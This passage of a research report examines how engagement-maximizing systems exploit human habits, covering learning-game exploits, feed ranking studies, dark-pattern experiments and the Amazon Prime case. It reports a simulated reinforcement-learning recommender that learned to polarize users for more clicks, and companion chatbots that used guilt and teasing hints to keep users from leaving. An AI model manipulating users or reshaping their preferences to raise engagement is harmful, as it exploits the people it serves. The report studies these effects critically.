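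Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that can randomize their moves. They built a game around the known hard problem of picking as many points in a network as possible without picking two that are connected. The optimizer earns money by "activating" a point and then "harvesting" it. If it activates two connected points, the learner tends to switch to an alarm action that earns the optimizer nothing. A plan that earns nearly the maximum would therefore reveal a good solution to the original problem.

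This offers learners little practical protection. The proofs use specially constructed games that get larger as the match gets longer, and they concern only the best or nearly best plan. An optimizer can profit from a much simpler plan, such as playing Top for half the match and Bottom for the rest. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman note that researchers have found efficient plans for auctions, contracts and persuasion. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the optimizer can best-respond to the learner's current probabilities each round. Its total then falls short of the best possible by no more than the learner's regret.

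### Whether people and bidding programs learn this way

The mean-based buyer gives a round from long ago as much weight as the latest one, and it doesn't account for why the price has changed. A person would probably not pay 1 for something worth 1/2 300 times in a row just because it used to be free. Braverman and colleagues reply that the mistake looks obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether a high price is permanent or temporary.

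The optimizer in these examples also relies on knowing the learner's rule and when the match will end, so that it can time the switch. According to *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), earlier work on repeated contracts found that uncertainty about the end date can reduce the optimizer's advantage.

None of these papers tests its results on people. The trust game showed that people can fall for a similar sequence over ten rounds, but it did not show that they keep running totals. The best-known field evidence comes from advertisers on the search engine Bing. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos found in 2015 that most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning, according to Braverman and colleagues.

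The researchers could not observe how much a click was worth to each advertiser, so they only checked whether there was any value that would make the advertiser's regret low. Low regret also doesn't make a bidder exploitable, since no-swap-regret learners have low regret too. To tell whether the auction result applies to these advertisers, we would need to know whether they keep making bids that used to be profitable after those bids stop being profitable.

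There is also little evidence that sellers do this. Braverman and colleagues point out that search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum prices, and that anecdotes suggest these prices change over time even when an advertiser has no competitors. Those changes could have many other explanations.

The best evidence suggests that some automated bidders are hard to exploit. Fikioris and colleagues report that large advertising platforms use a simple method called pacing, in which a program bids a fraction of what each ad slot is worth to the advertiser. It raises the fraction when it has spent too little of its budget and lowers it when it has spent too much. For example, it might bid $1.20 today for a slot worth $2, then $1.10 after overspending. The program tracks spending instead of comparing the past payoffs of different bids, so a seller can't build up a good record for one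 bid and then exploit that record in the same way.

In earlier work, Fikioris and colleagues proved that the simplest version of this method prevents an optimizer from getting more than the budget-adjusted Stackelberg value in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The proof requires a mild assumption about how the value of the slots varies, and real platforms may use more complicated programs than the version it covers.

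## Feeds that optimize for engagement

A social media company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. Large platforms therefore rank posts mainly by expected engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Engagement rises when a feed shows people things they value, but also when it exploits a habit they would like to break. Users have no program tracking their time the way an advertiser's bidding program tracks its budget.

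### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app, the ranking program chooses among far more posts than the person could read. It uses records of what this person and others did before to predict how the person would respond to each post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of response, such as replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. TikTok's program reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

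The program then combines its predictions into one score, typically by multiplying the probability of each kind of response by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10, whether the reply is a thank-you or an angry correction. A photo of a friend's dog has a 10% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A sneering post about politics has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and appears first in the feed.

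Companies also run A/B tests on whole ranking programs and keep the versions that bring people back. Both the ranking and the tests rely on revealed preferences, meaning what people's clicks and choices suggest they want. Stated preferences, which are what people say they want on reflection, have little influence on most feeds because platforms rarely observe them. Few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, while everyone who scrolls leaves a record of what they looked at.

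### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person scrolling through a feed. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope that the host will move the bowl out of reach. The model assumes that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behavior rather than from greed.

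In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*. If it does, the person continues to the next post without deciding whether to stay. Otherwise, the reflective self decides.

After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing more from that session. While it is interested, a post is worth *v* on average. Each post also takes up time the person could have spent on something else, which is worth *W*.

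The interested part of a session lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. After that the person would like to leave, but keeps scrolling for as long as each post happens to catch the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, which bring no benefit and still cost *W* each. Altogether:

Average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

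The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows about the impulsive self, so it stays away if the average net benefit would be negative.

Suppose *q* is 0.9, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. The interested part then lasts 10 posts and is worth 10. The table shows what happens as the platform picks posts with a stronger impulsive pull and nothing else changes:

| Impulsive pull (*p*) | Posts viewed after losing interest | Session length | Net benefit |
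|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 if the person came | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, engagement almost doubles while the benefit falls by 90%. Sessions are longest at a *p* of 10/11, where they average 20 posts and the person's net benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the impulsive pull varies, the feed that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. If the pull is slightly stronger, the person quits. A company that tracked only session length would see sessions get steadily longer until some of its heaviest users suddenly deleted their accounts.

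The company can't determine the net benefit from session lengths alone. A feed with no impulsive pull could also average 19 posts per session if its posts stayed interesting for longer, with *q* at about 0.947. Its net benefit would then be 19 instead of 1.

Impulsive pull isn't always bad, since gripping posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the average value of a post is 2 + 0.4*p* instead of a constant 2. The net benefit then rises from 10 with no pull to 11 when *p* is 0.5, and falls after that. A platform would need to know where this peak is, and it can't find it by maximizing engagement, which keeps rising well past that point.

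Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that fit the model's account of long sessions with little benefit. People who agreed to stop using social media were no less happy afterward, and some were happier. But the model assumes that people correctly estimate their own average benefit. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay might keep opening the app after the benefit has turned negative, so real losses could be larger than the model predicts. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. It leaves out any lasting effect of the posts on what the person likes, so it describes how a feed exploits a weakness but not how it might shape one.

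### What Twitter's ranking selected in 2023

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in the United States about individual posts to find out whether their feeds diverged from what they said they wanted. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most striking results afterward.

Earlier studies had found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but people may simply follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues therefore compared two sets of tweets for each participant. A browser extension collected, and hid from view, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown. The second set was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, judging what each tweet's author felt, what they themselves felt, and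 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the average difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much each rating usually varied in the chronological timeline:

| Rating | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
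| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The effect on anger was even larger among political tweets, at 0.75 for anger expressed in the tweets and 0.37 for anger felt by readers. With Twitter's ranking, readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a platform wants people to come back in a good mood.

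The evidence that this exploited anyone is mixed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, and participants disliked the political tweets it chose. The feed therefore seems to have favored revealed preferences at the expense of stated ones. But participants slightly preferred its tweets overall, so some of the extra time may have gone to non-political tweets they were glad to see. The audit didn't measure how long anyone spent on political and non-political tweets separately.

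Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, then kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed showed less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much as before toward the other side. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore reinforce the views they already hold. This can be bad for political debate even if the feed is what people would choose on reflection.

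The small pool of tweets may have contributed to this result. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed became much less hostile toward opponents without showing more tweets from the reader's own side.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers only two and a half weeks. Twitter became X that July, so the results are best read as describing one ranking program at one time. The comparison may also understate the program's influence. People often follow accounts that the program has shown them, so the chronological timeline already reflected some of the program's earlier rankings.

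### Rewarding likes and shares

Because an audit compares finished feeds, it can't show how a feed came to favor such posts. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site to observe this process from the start (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 2026).

In the first of two experiments, run in May and June 2025, 432 people saw lists of ten articles in random order. The articles in each list covered the same event but came from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Participants clicked on one article in each list and said whether they would like or share it on social media. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. People favored articles that matched their own views. Those with extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with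 30% to 40% for everyone else.

In the second experiment, the clicks of 1,534 people changed the rankings that later participants saw. One version showed everyone the same list and gave an article 1 point per click. The other kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers, and added 100 points for each like or share.

With the shared list, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of 10. With separate lists and a reward for sharing, they fell to 5.5 for right-leaning readers, while far-right articles climbed from 7.7 to 3.2. Left-leaning readers' lists changed similarly, but less. Both groups clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist articles.

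This ranking program only adds up points, so it can't plan or learn anything about an individual. It still turns the habits of its most active users into a ranking for everyone on their side. People with extreme views share more, so their favorites rise, and less extreme readers click on whatever is near the top because they usually start there.

D'Ignazi and colleagues see a parallel in Facebook's 2018 update, which gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions. The experiment can't establish how large the effect was on Facebook, because participants had to pick exactly one article and their likes and shares were hypothetical.

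The human experiment also introduced personal lists and rewarded shares at the same time, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. In simulations based on the first experiment's data, personal lists had the stronger effect on polarization. The measure of extreme reading rose clearly for gender policy, vaccination and immigration but not for climate change. Each topic had only three separate runs of each version, too few for a significance test that treats each run as one observation. The experiment measured what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed.

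### Feeds that people put together themselves

In the Twitter audit, people could only rate tweets that others had picked for them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 build a feed themselves.

The participants first spent a minute scrolling through eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what their ideal feed would contain. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources, but while scrolling they hadn't engaged with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

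In an interview, each participant then chose and ranked posts from a set of 15 for an imaginary young person, such as a liberal activist or a curious independent. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly generated feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If people's values had nothing to do with engagement, the resemblance should have been about the same. Participants tended to leave out or rank low the posts that had attracted the most engagement.

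This was partly due to the study's design. The researchers chose many of the posts as contrasting pairs, such as a conspiracy theory and a fact-check, and left out four people who had shown no gap between their coins and their clicks, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Participants were also choosing for someone else while a researcher listened, which may have encouraged them to pick what a responsible person ought to read. The engagement feed ranked posts by total popularity, whereas a real one would have tailored them to the reader.

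The self-made feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed, whereas the simulated feed in the Twitter audit narrowed people's reading. Both results may be right, since someone may prefer to hear from their own side when choosing tweets for themselves but favor variety when designing a feed for a stranger. Kim and colleagues also note that 30% of their participants were political independents. Stated preferences seem to depend a good deal on how people are asked, which makes them a less reliable standard than the phrase "what people want on reflection" suggests.

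### Making users easier to please

The feeds described so far catered to people's existing tastes. A feed could also change those tastes, as in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested whether a standard learning program would discover this strategy without being told to look for it.

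Their program recommends 30 articles in a row to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing one each time, and earns a point per click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. The researchers also programmed users with a political leaning to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing one from the opposing side, up to a 75% chance.

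To see how this might increase clicks, suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to bring the strongly left-wing user to that limit. Showing only left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks on average. Showing eight right-wing articles and then 22 left-wing ones would get 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3. The second plan gets more clicks only if the program makes at least 15 recommendations, because it first has to make up for the clicks lost on the right-wing articles.

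The program used Q-learning, like the simulated learner in the two-button task, but it counted future clicks as well as the next one. With left-wing users, it learned a policy with three phases:

- For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles to find out what the user liked.
- In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, though the user rarely clicked on them.
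- In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles to a user who now clicked on them more often.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users didn't change in response to its recommendations, and it gave them what they already liked. In the first and last of the three phases, the recommender exploits the user's tastes, and in the middle phase it shapes them. It followed the same phases with simulated users that weren't in its training.

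Polarizing users gained the program few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The rule got about as many clicks without systematically polarizing users, though its random recommendations would have had some of the same effect by chance. Each time the researchers retrained the learning program, it polarized users again. They take this as a warning that a program may settle on a harmful policy even when a safer one would do nearly as well.

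The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy if one exists. It provides no evidence that one exists for real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users to polarize. They based this behavior on experiments in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions, but they heavily simplified the effect. They acknowledge that their results add little to what is known about how tampering would look in a real feed.

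### Whether a real feed has done this

No published study appears to have shown a deployed feed shaping its users' preferences to earn more engagement later. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a program as exploiting user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend had its recommendations not affected later preferences. In a simulation, a researcher can test for this by switching that effect off and training the program again. This would be very hard to show for a deployed feed, because nobody can switch the effect off in real users and outsiders can't retrain a company's program.

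Researchers have made more progress on whether feeds change people's opinions, whatever the reason. Milli and colleagues report that Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over periods of two weeks to three months. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

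Ranking can affect attitudes, however. D'Ignazi and colleagues describe a field experiment in which a browser extension moved posts with anti-democratic or hostile partisan content up or down in people's feeds. Hostility toward the other party rose when these posts moved up and fell when they moved down. This shows that a feed could shape its users' attitudes, but not that a program would learn to choose such rankings, because the researchers chose them.

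The findings of no effect also have limits. If a feed rewards angry posts, people learn to write more of them. Everyone then sees more anger, including the people in an experiment's comparison group, so comparing the two groups misses this part of the effect. A few months may also be too short to see a change in someone's politics.

Some of the technical conditions for user tampering are already in place. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommendation systems. But evidence from real feeds supports only a narrower claim, that engagement ranking can favor posts people say they don't want. Such ranking exploits an existing habit, and its measured effects are modest.

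### Habit, addiction and the courts

Some psychologists think "addiction," the term regulators and plaintiffs usually use, is the wrong word for most heavy use of social media. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users for *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025). About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% reported symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood attribute most frequent use to habit, in which a cue such as a free moment or a buzzing phone sets off a behavior automatically. In a separate experiment, encouraging people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it.

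The distinction matters for treatment, but a feed can exploit a habit that isn't an addiction. In the two-selves model, a person can scroll through nine unwanted posts per session without any withdrawal symptoms. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their model, unlike standard models of addiction, leaves out how past use changes the body and therefore the value of using or not using later. In this report's terms, a feed that relies on a scrolling habit exploits it, and a feed that causes an addiction also shapes its users. Anderson and Wood's figures are evidence against widespread addiction, but they don't measure how many people stay longer than they would like.

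The European Commission has been investigating addictive design under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings against TikTok, objecting to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It issued preliminary findings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in July. Preliminary findings describe a suspected violation, and the company can reply before the Commission decides.

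On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, a young woman who says she became addicted as a child, won $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

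A verdict about one person can't establish how common addiction is. It also concerns the whole product, which includes both features that designers choose, such as infinite scrolling, and a ranking program that learns which posts to show. A jury can find the product harmful without deciding how much each contributed.

A larger trial opened in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Several states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial ended after eight days, when Meta and most US states reached a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, so it produced no ruling on whether the features cause compulsive use. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge approved the deal the same day, according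 to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The settlement changes the product mainly by limiting when and how long teenagers can use it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta must also stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has and offer them a feed without personalized ranking.

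In the two-selves model, a time limit stops unwanted scrolling but can also stop scrolling the person values, since it depends only on the clock. The optional feed changes the ranking. A teenager could choose it in a reflective moment and keep it during impulsive ones, but those who never change the setting will still get the personalized feed. Bansal and Hendrix quote a critic who notes that the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scrolling. It does require prompts to take a break, which at least give the reflective self a chance to decide whether to continue.

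About $5 billion of Meta's multistate settlement depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will drop to one hour. Texas made a separate agreement with Meta, which brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

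The settlement doesn't cover lawsuits by individuals or school districts. About 1,200 districts are suing social media companies over the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). The first of these cases set for trial came from Breathitt County in eastern Kentucky. YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled it before Meta did in May, less than four weeks before the trial was due to start.

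## Dark patterns found by testing on users

A ranking program chooses the posts in a feed, but people design the screens around them, including the buttons for joining, paying and leaving. Companies can choose between designs with A/B tests, and the winning design may be a dark pattern that nobody intended, as in Klenk's example. The interface designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2009.

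### How a test finds a habit

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a screen. This makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in sign-ups almost certainly comes from the difference between the screens. The company keeps the winning version and tests the next idea against it. After fifty rounds, the screen combines all the changes that won.

Suppose one designer ticks a box in advance, another shrinks the "decline" link, and a third spreads cancellation over several pages. The first change exploits people's tendency to accept defaults, the second their inattention, and the third their reluctance to start over after losing their place. The designers may only have wanted a tidier page. The test measures how many people signed up or stayed, but not why, so the company can exploit all three habits without identifying them. Although people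 supply the ideas, the company as a whole acts as an optimizer because it uses the score to choose which ideas to keep.

The ring attacker in Go needed about a million games against one opponent. A company can run as many trials by testing each of a million visitors once. Even if some of them learn to spot a trick, it still works on new visitors with the same habits.

Large companies can also detect small effects because they can test on more visitors. If a change raises sign-ups from 11% to 12%, a test with 1,000 visitors per version will usually miss it, because the difference is less than one standard error. With 100,000 visitors per version, the difference is about seven standard errors. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) cites a survey of about 11,000 shopping sites that found dark patterns on more than 11% of them, most often on the most popular sites.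 Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect companies use these designs because private A/B tests have shown them to be profitable, but they call this a hunch.

### Selling a plan that few people wanted

Luguri and Strahilevitz recruited 1,963 American adults for an online survey about privacy to measure the effect. Near the end, participants read that they had been signed up for an identity theft protection plan because they seemed concerned about privacy. The plan would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month unless they declined it. The plan was fictitious, but the researchers claimed to have worked out participants' mailing addresses to make them believe their own money was at stake.

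Each participant saw one of three sets of screens, chosen at random:

- **Neutral:** One screen offered "Accept" and "Decline."
- **Mild:** The first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)," already selected, and "Other options." People who chose the second then had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason for declining.
- **Aggressive:** After the same first two screens came three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. The next screen asked whether people were sure they wanted to decline. The answers were "Yes" and "No, cancel," and "No, cancel" accepted the plan.

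With the neutral screen, 11.3% of people accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% with the mild screens and 41.9% with the aggressive ones. Most of those who accepted in the mild and aggressive groups did so on the first screen. Even when people who walked out are counted as refusals, 19% of the mild group and 24% of the aggressive group accepted on that screen.

Tripling the price made no measurable difference to how many people accepted the plan. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that the higher price may have made the six free months look more valuable. Education made no clear difference with the neutral screen. With the mild screens, less educated people were more likely to accept, even after adjusting for income. They were also more likely to accept with the aggressive screens, but that relationship disappeared after adjusting for income.

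The aggressive screens annoyed people most, with an average irritation of 3.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.05 for the mild screens and 2.96 for the neutral one. Sixty-five people quit during the aggressive screens, giving up their pay for a survey they had nearly finished, compared with nine during the mild ones. The extra irritation came from people who declined. Those who accepted were no more annoyed than people who had accepted the neutral offer. The one measurable drawback of the mild screens was that people were less interested in another study by the same researchers.

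Participants may have clicked "accept" partly to finish the survey and collect their pay, so the effect could be smaller among shoppers. Some people in the aggressive group may also have changed their minds after reading about identity theft. That can't explain the effect of the first screen, which gave no such information.

### What a sign-up score would choose

Suppose a company ran the same comparison as an A/B test. At the rates in the experiment, it would get these results:

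| Screens | Sign-ups per 1,000 people who finish | Sign-ups per 1,000 who start | Walk-outs per 1,000 who start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 113 | 113 | No chance to walk out |
| Mild | 258 | 255 | 15 |
| Aggressive | 419 | 372 | 111 |

With 1,000 finished visits per version, the aggressive screens get 306 more sign-ups than the neutral one. Because the groups are alike, only about 113 people in each would have accepted a neutral offer. Even if none of the other 306 wanted the plan, a test scored on sign-ups would count them all as successes. If people who left before finishing are counted as refusals, the aggressive screens still lead by 259.

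A company that also cared about losing visitors might choose the mild screens over the aggressive ones. For every 1,000 people who start, the aggressive screens bring in about 118 more sign-ups than the mild ones but drive away about 97 more visitors. The mild screens are therefore the company's best choice if losing a visitor costs it between about 1.2 and nine times what a sign-up is worth. A company that watches for annoyance could easily settle on mild dark patterns, which is why Luguri and Strahilevitz think the case for regulating those is especially strong.

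### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

The best-documented commercial case is Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 for enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to cancel.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) describes a page that Amazon showed many shoppers on their way to the checkout. Clicking its orange button, which in one version read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery," enrolled them in Prime, even if they never completed their purchase. To continue without joining, they had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery." Amazon then charged new members' saved cards, either immediately or after a free trial, and renewed the membership until they cancelled.

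Amazon's internal name for the online cancellation process was "Iliad." Members who had already clicked to end their membership had to confirm their decision on three more pages:

1. The first page advertised Prime's benefits. For years, its button carried labels such as "Cancel My Benefits," but clicking it only led to the next page.
2. The second page offered other payment plans and discounts.
3. The third page finally let them end the membership, alongside options to keep it, pause it or get a reminder later.

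According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), cancelling took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone. Many of the links along the way took people out of the process before they had cancelled. An Amazon working group found that some members left early because they thought they had already cancelled, according to the complaint.

Daniel Castro of the technology think tank ITIF (2023) called the case "weak tea" because its main evidence was that joining took two clicks and cancelling took six. A click count is a poor measure of how many people a design stops. The court cited more relevant evidence that many people who started the Iliad cancellation process but didn't finish it used no Prime benefits over the next 90 days. Amazon presented evidence that customers could find, understand and complete the process.

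### What Amazon's tests showed

The most detailed public account of Amazon's tests is the FTC complaint, which quotes company documents but presents only the FTC's side. In 2018, Amazon tried clearer Prime sign-up screens on a small group of US customers. It changed "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial," shortened the link for declining to "No Thanks," and moved the price and renewal terms out of the fine print. According to the complaint, subscriptions fell and the Prime department ended the project. The size of the drop is redacted in the public version.

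In September 2020, Amazon added a "No thanks" button, made the price easier to see, and labeled the sign-up button more clearly. Subscriptions fell again, and executives brought back the old screens that December. The FTC alleges that Amazon tried clearer screens four times between 2018 and 2021, and that each time subscriptions fell and executives reversed the changes.

A clearly stated price can put off someone who would have enjoyed the service, so fewer sign-ups don't prove that the missing customers would have joined by accident. But an internal memo from 2020 explained the effect much as the FTC does, saying that clearer screens would "right size" membership to people who had joined on purpose.

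According to the complaint, two Amazon departments also disagreed about these screens. The Prime department, which Amazon judged by its number of subscribers, opposed changes that would lower that number. The design department wanted the changes, and Amazon judged it partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. In 2019, the executive in charge of both departments allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups."

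According to a 2020 memo, Amazon's experiments used the existing, unclear design as the baseline for every new one. Any version that stopped accidental sign-ups therefore looked like a loss.

This is evidence that a sign-up score helped keep dark patterns in place. It doesn't establish whether Amazon found them through earlier tests or its designers chose them deliberately.

Amazon also had information about the harm. One internal document called unintentional enrollment "an unspoken cancer," and the FTC quotes another remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world." Amazon surveyed people who cancelled, and in 2020 it estimated how many subscribers didn't know they had joined, so it could have subtracted those people from its score. The complaint alleges that Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, defended the situation by arguing that people who joined unknowingly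 would see how good the program was and stay.

Amazon disputed much of this. Several employees testified that few people joined by accident, and the executives named in the lawsuit testified that they didn't consider the screens deceptive. On September 17, 2025, the court ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. It left a jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple.

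Amazon settled on September 25, during the trial, so the jury never reached a verdict. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would cover an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The company must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms clearly, and let people cancel easily by the same method they used to join. These requirements will affect its operations for a decade, according to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule*.

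Amazon made some changes before the settlement. A former Amazon researcher testified that the company had made sign-up clearer in response to FTC scrutiny (Yuan, 2025, *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*). Amazon had also cut Iliad from three pages to two in March 2023. It apparently made these changes because of the threat of legal action, even though its test results had weighed against them.

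### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

A chatbot can make leaving harder by what it says. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then send a farewell. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified all 1,200 by hand.

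Of the 1,000 replies from five of the six apps, 37.4% were manipulative by the study's criteria. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the rate across all six was about 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a specially built chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes:

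| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Wording in the experiment | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting it's too soon to leave | 34.2% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds |
| Acting hurt or abandoned | 21.1% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something to miss | 15.5% | "I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds |
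| Pretending to hold the user back | 13.4% | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plain farewell | Not applicable | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics in the experiment kept people chatting longer than a plain farewell did. Hinting that they would miss something by leaving worked best. People who received that reply sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after a plain farewell.

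Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the hint, and anger helped explain why they sent more messages after all five tactics, so the extra time was not a sign of enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "You can't stop me," which would count as engagement in a test scored on messages.

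In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Acting hurt and pretending to hold the user back both clearly raised that likelihood, but hinting that the user would miss something did not. If real users respond the same way, a company that tested for both longer chats and fewer cancellations would keep the hint.

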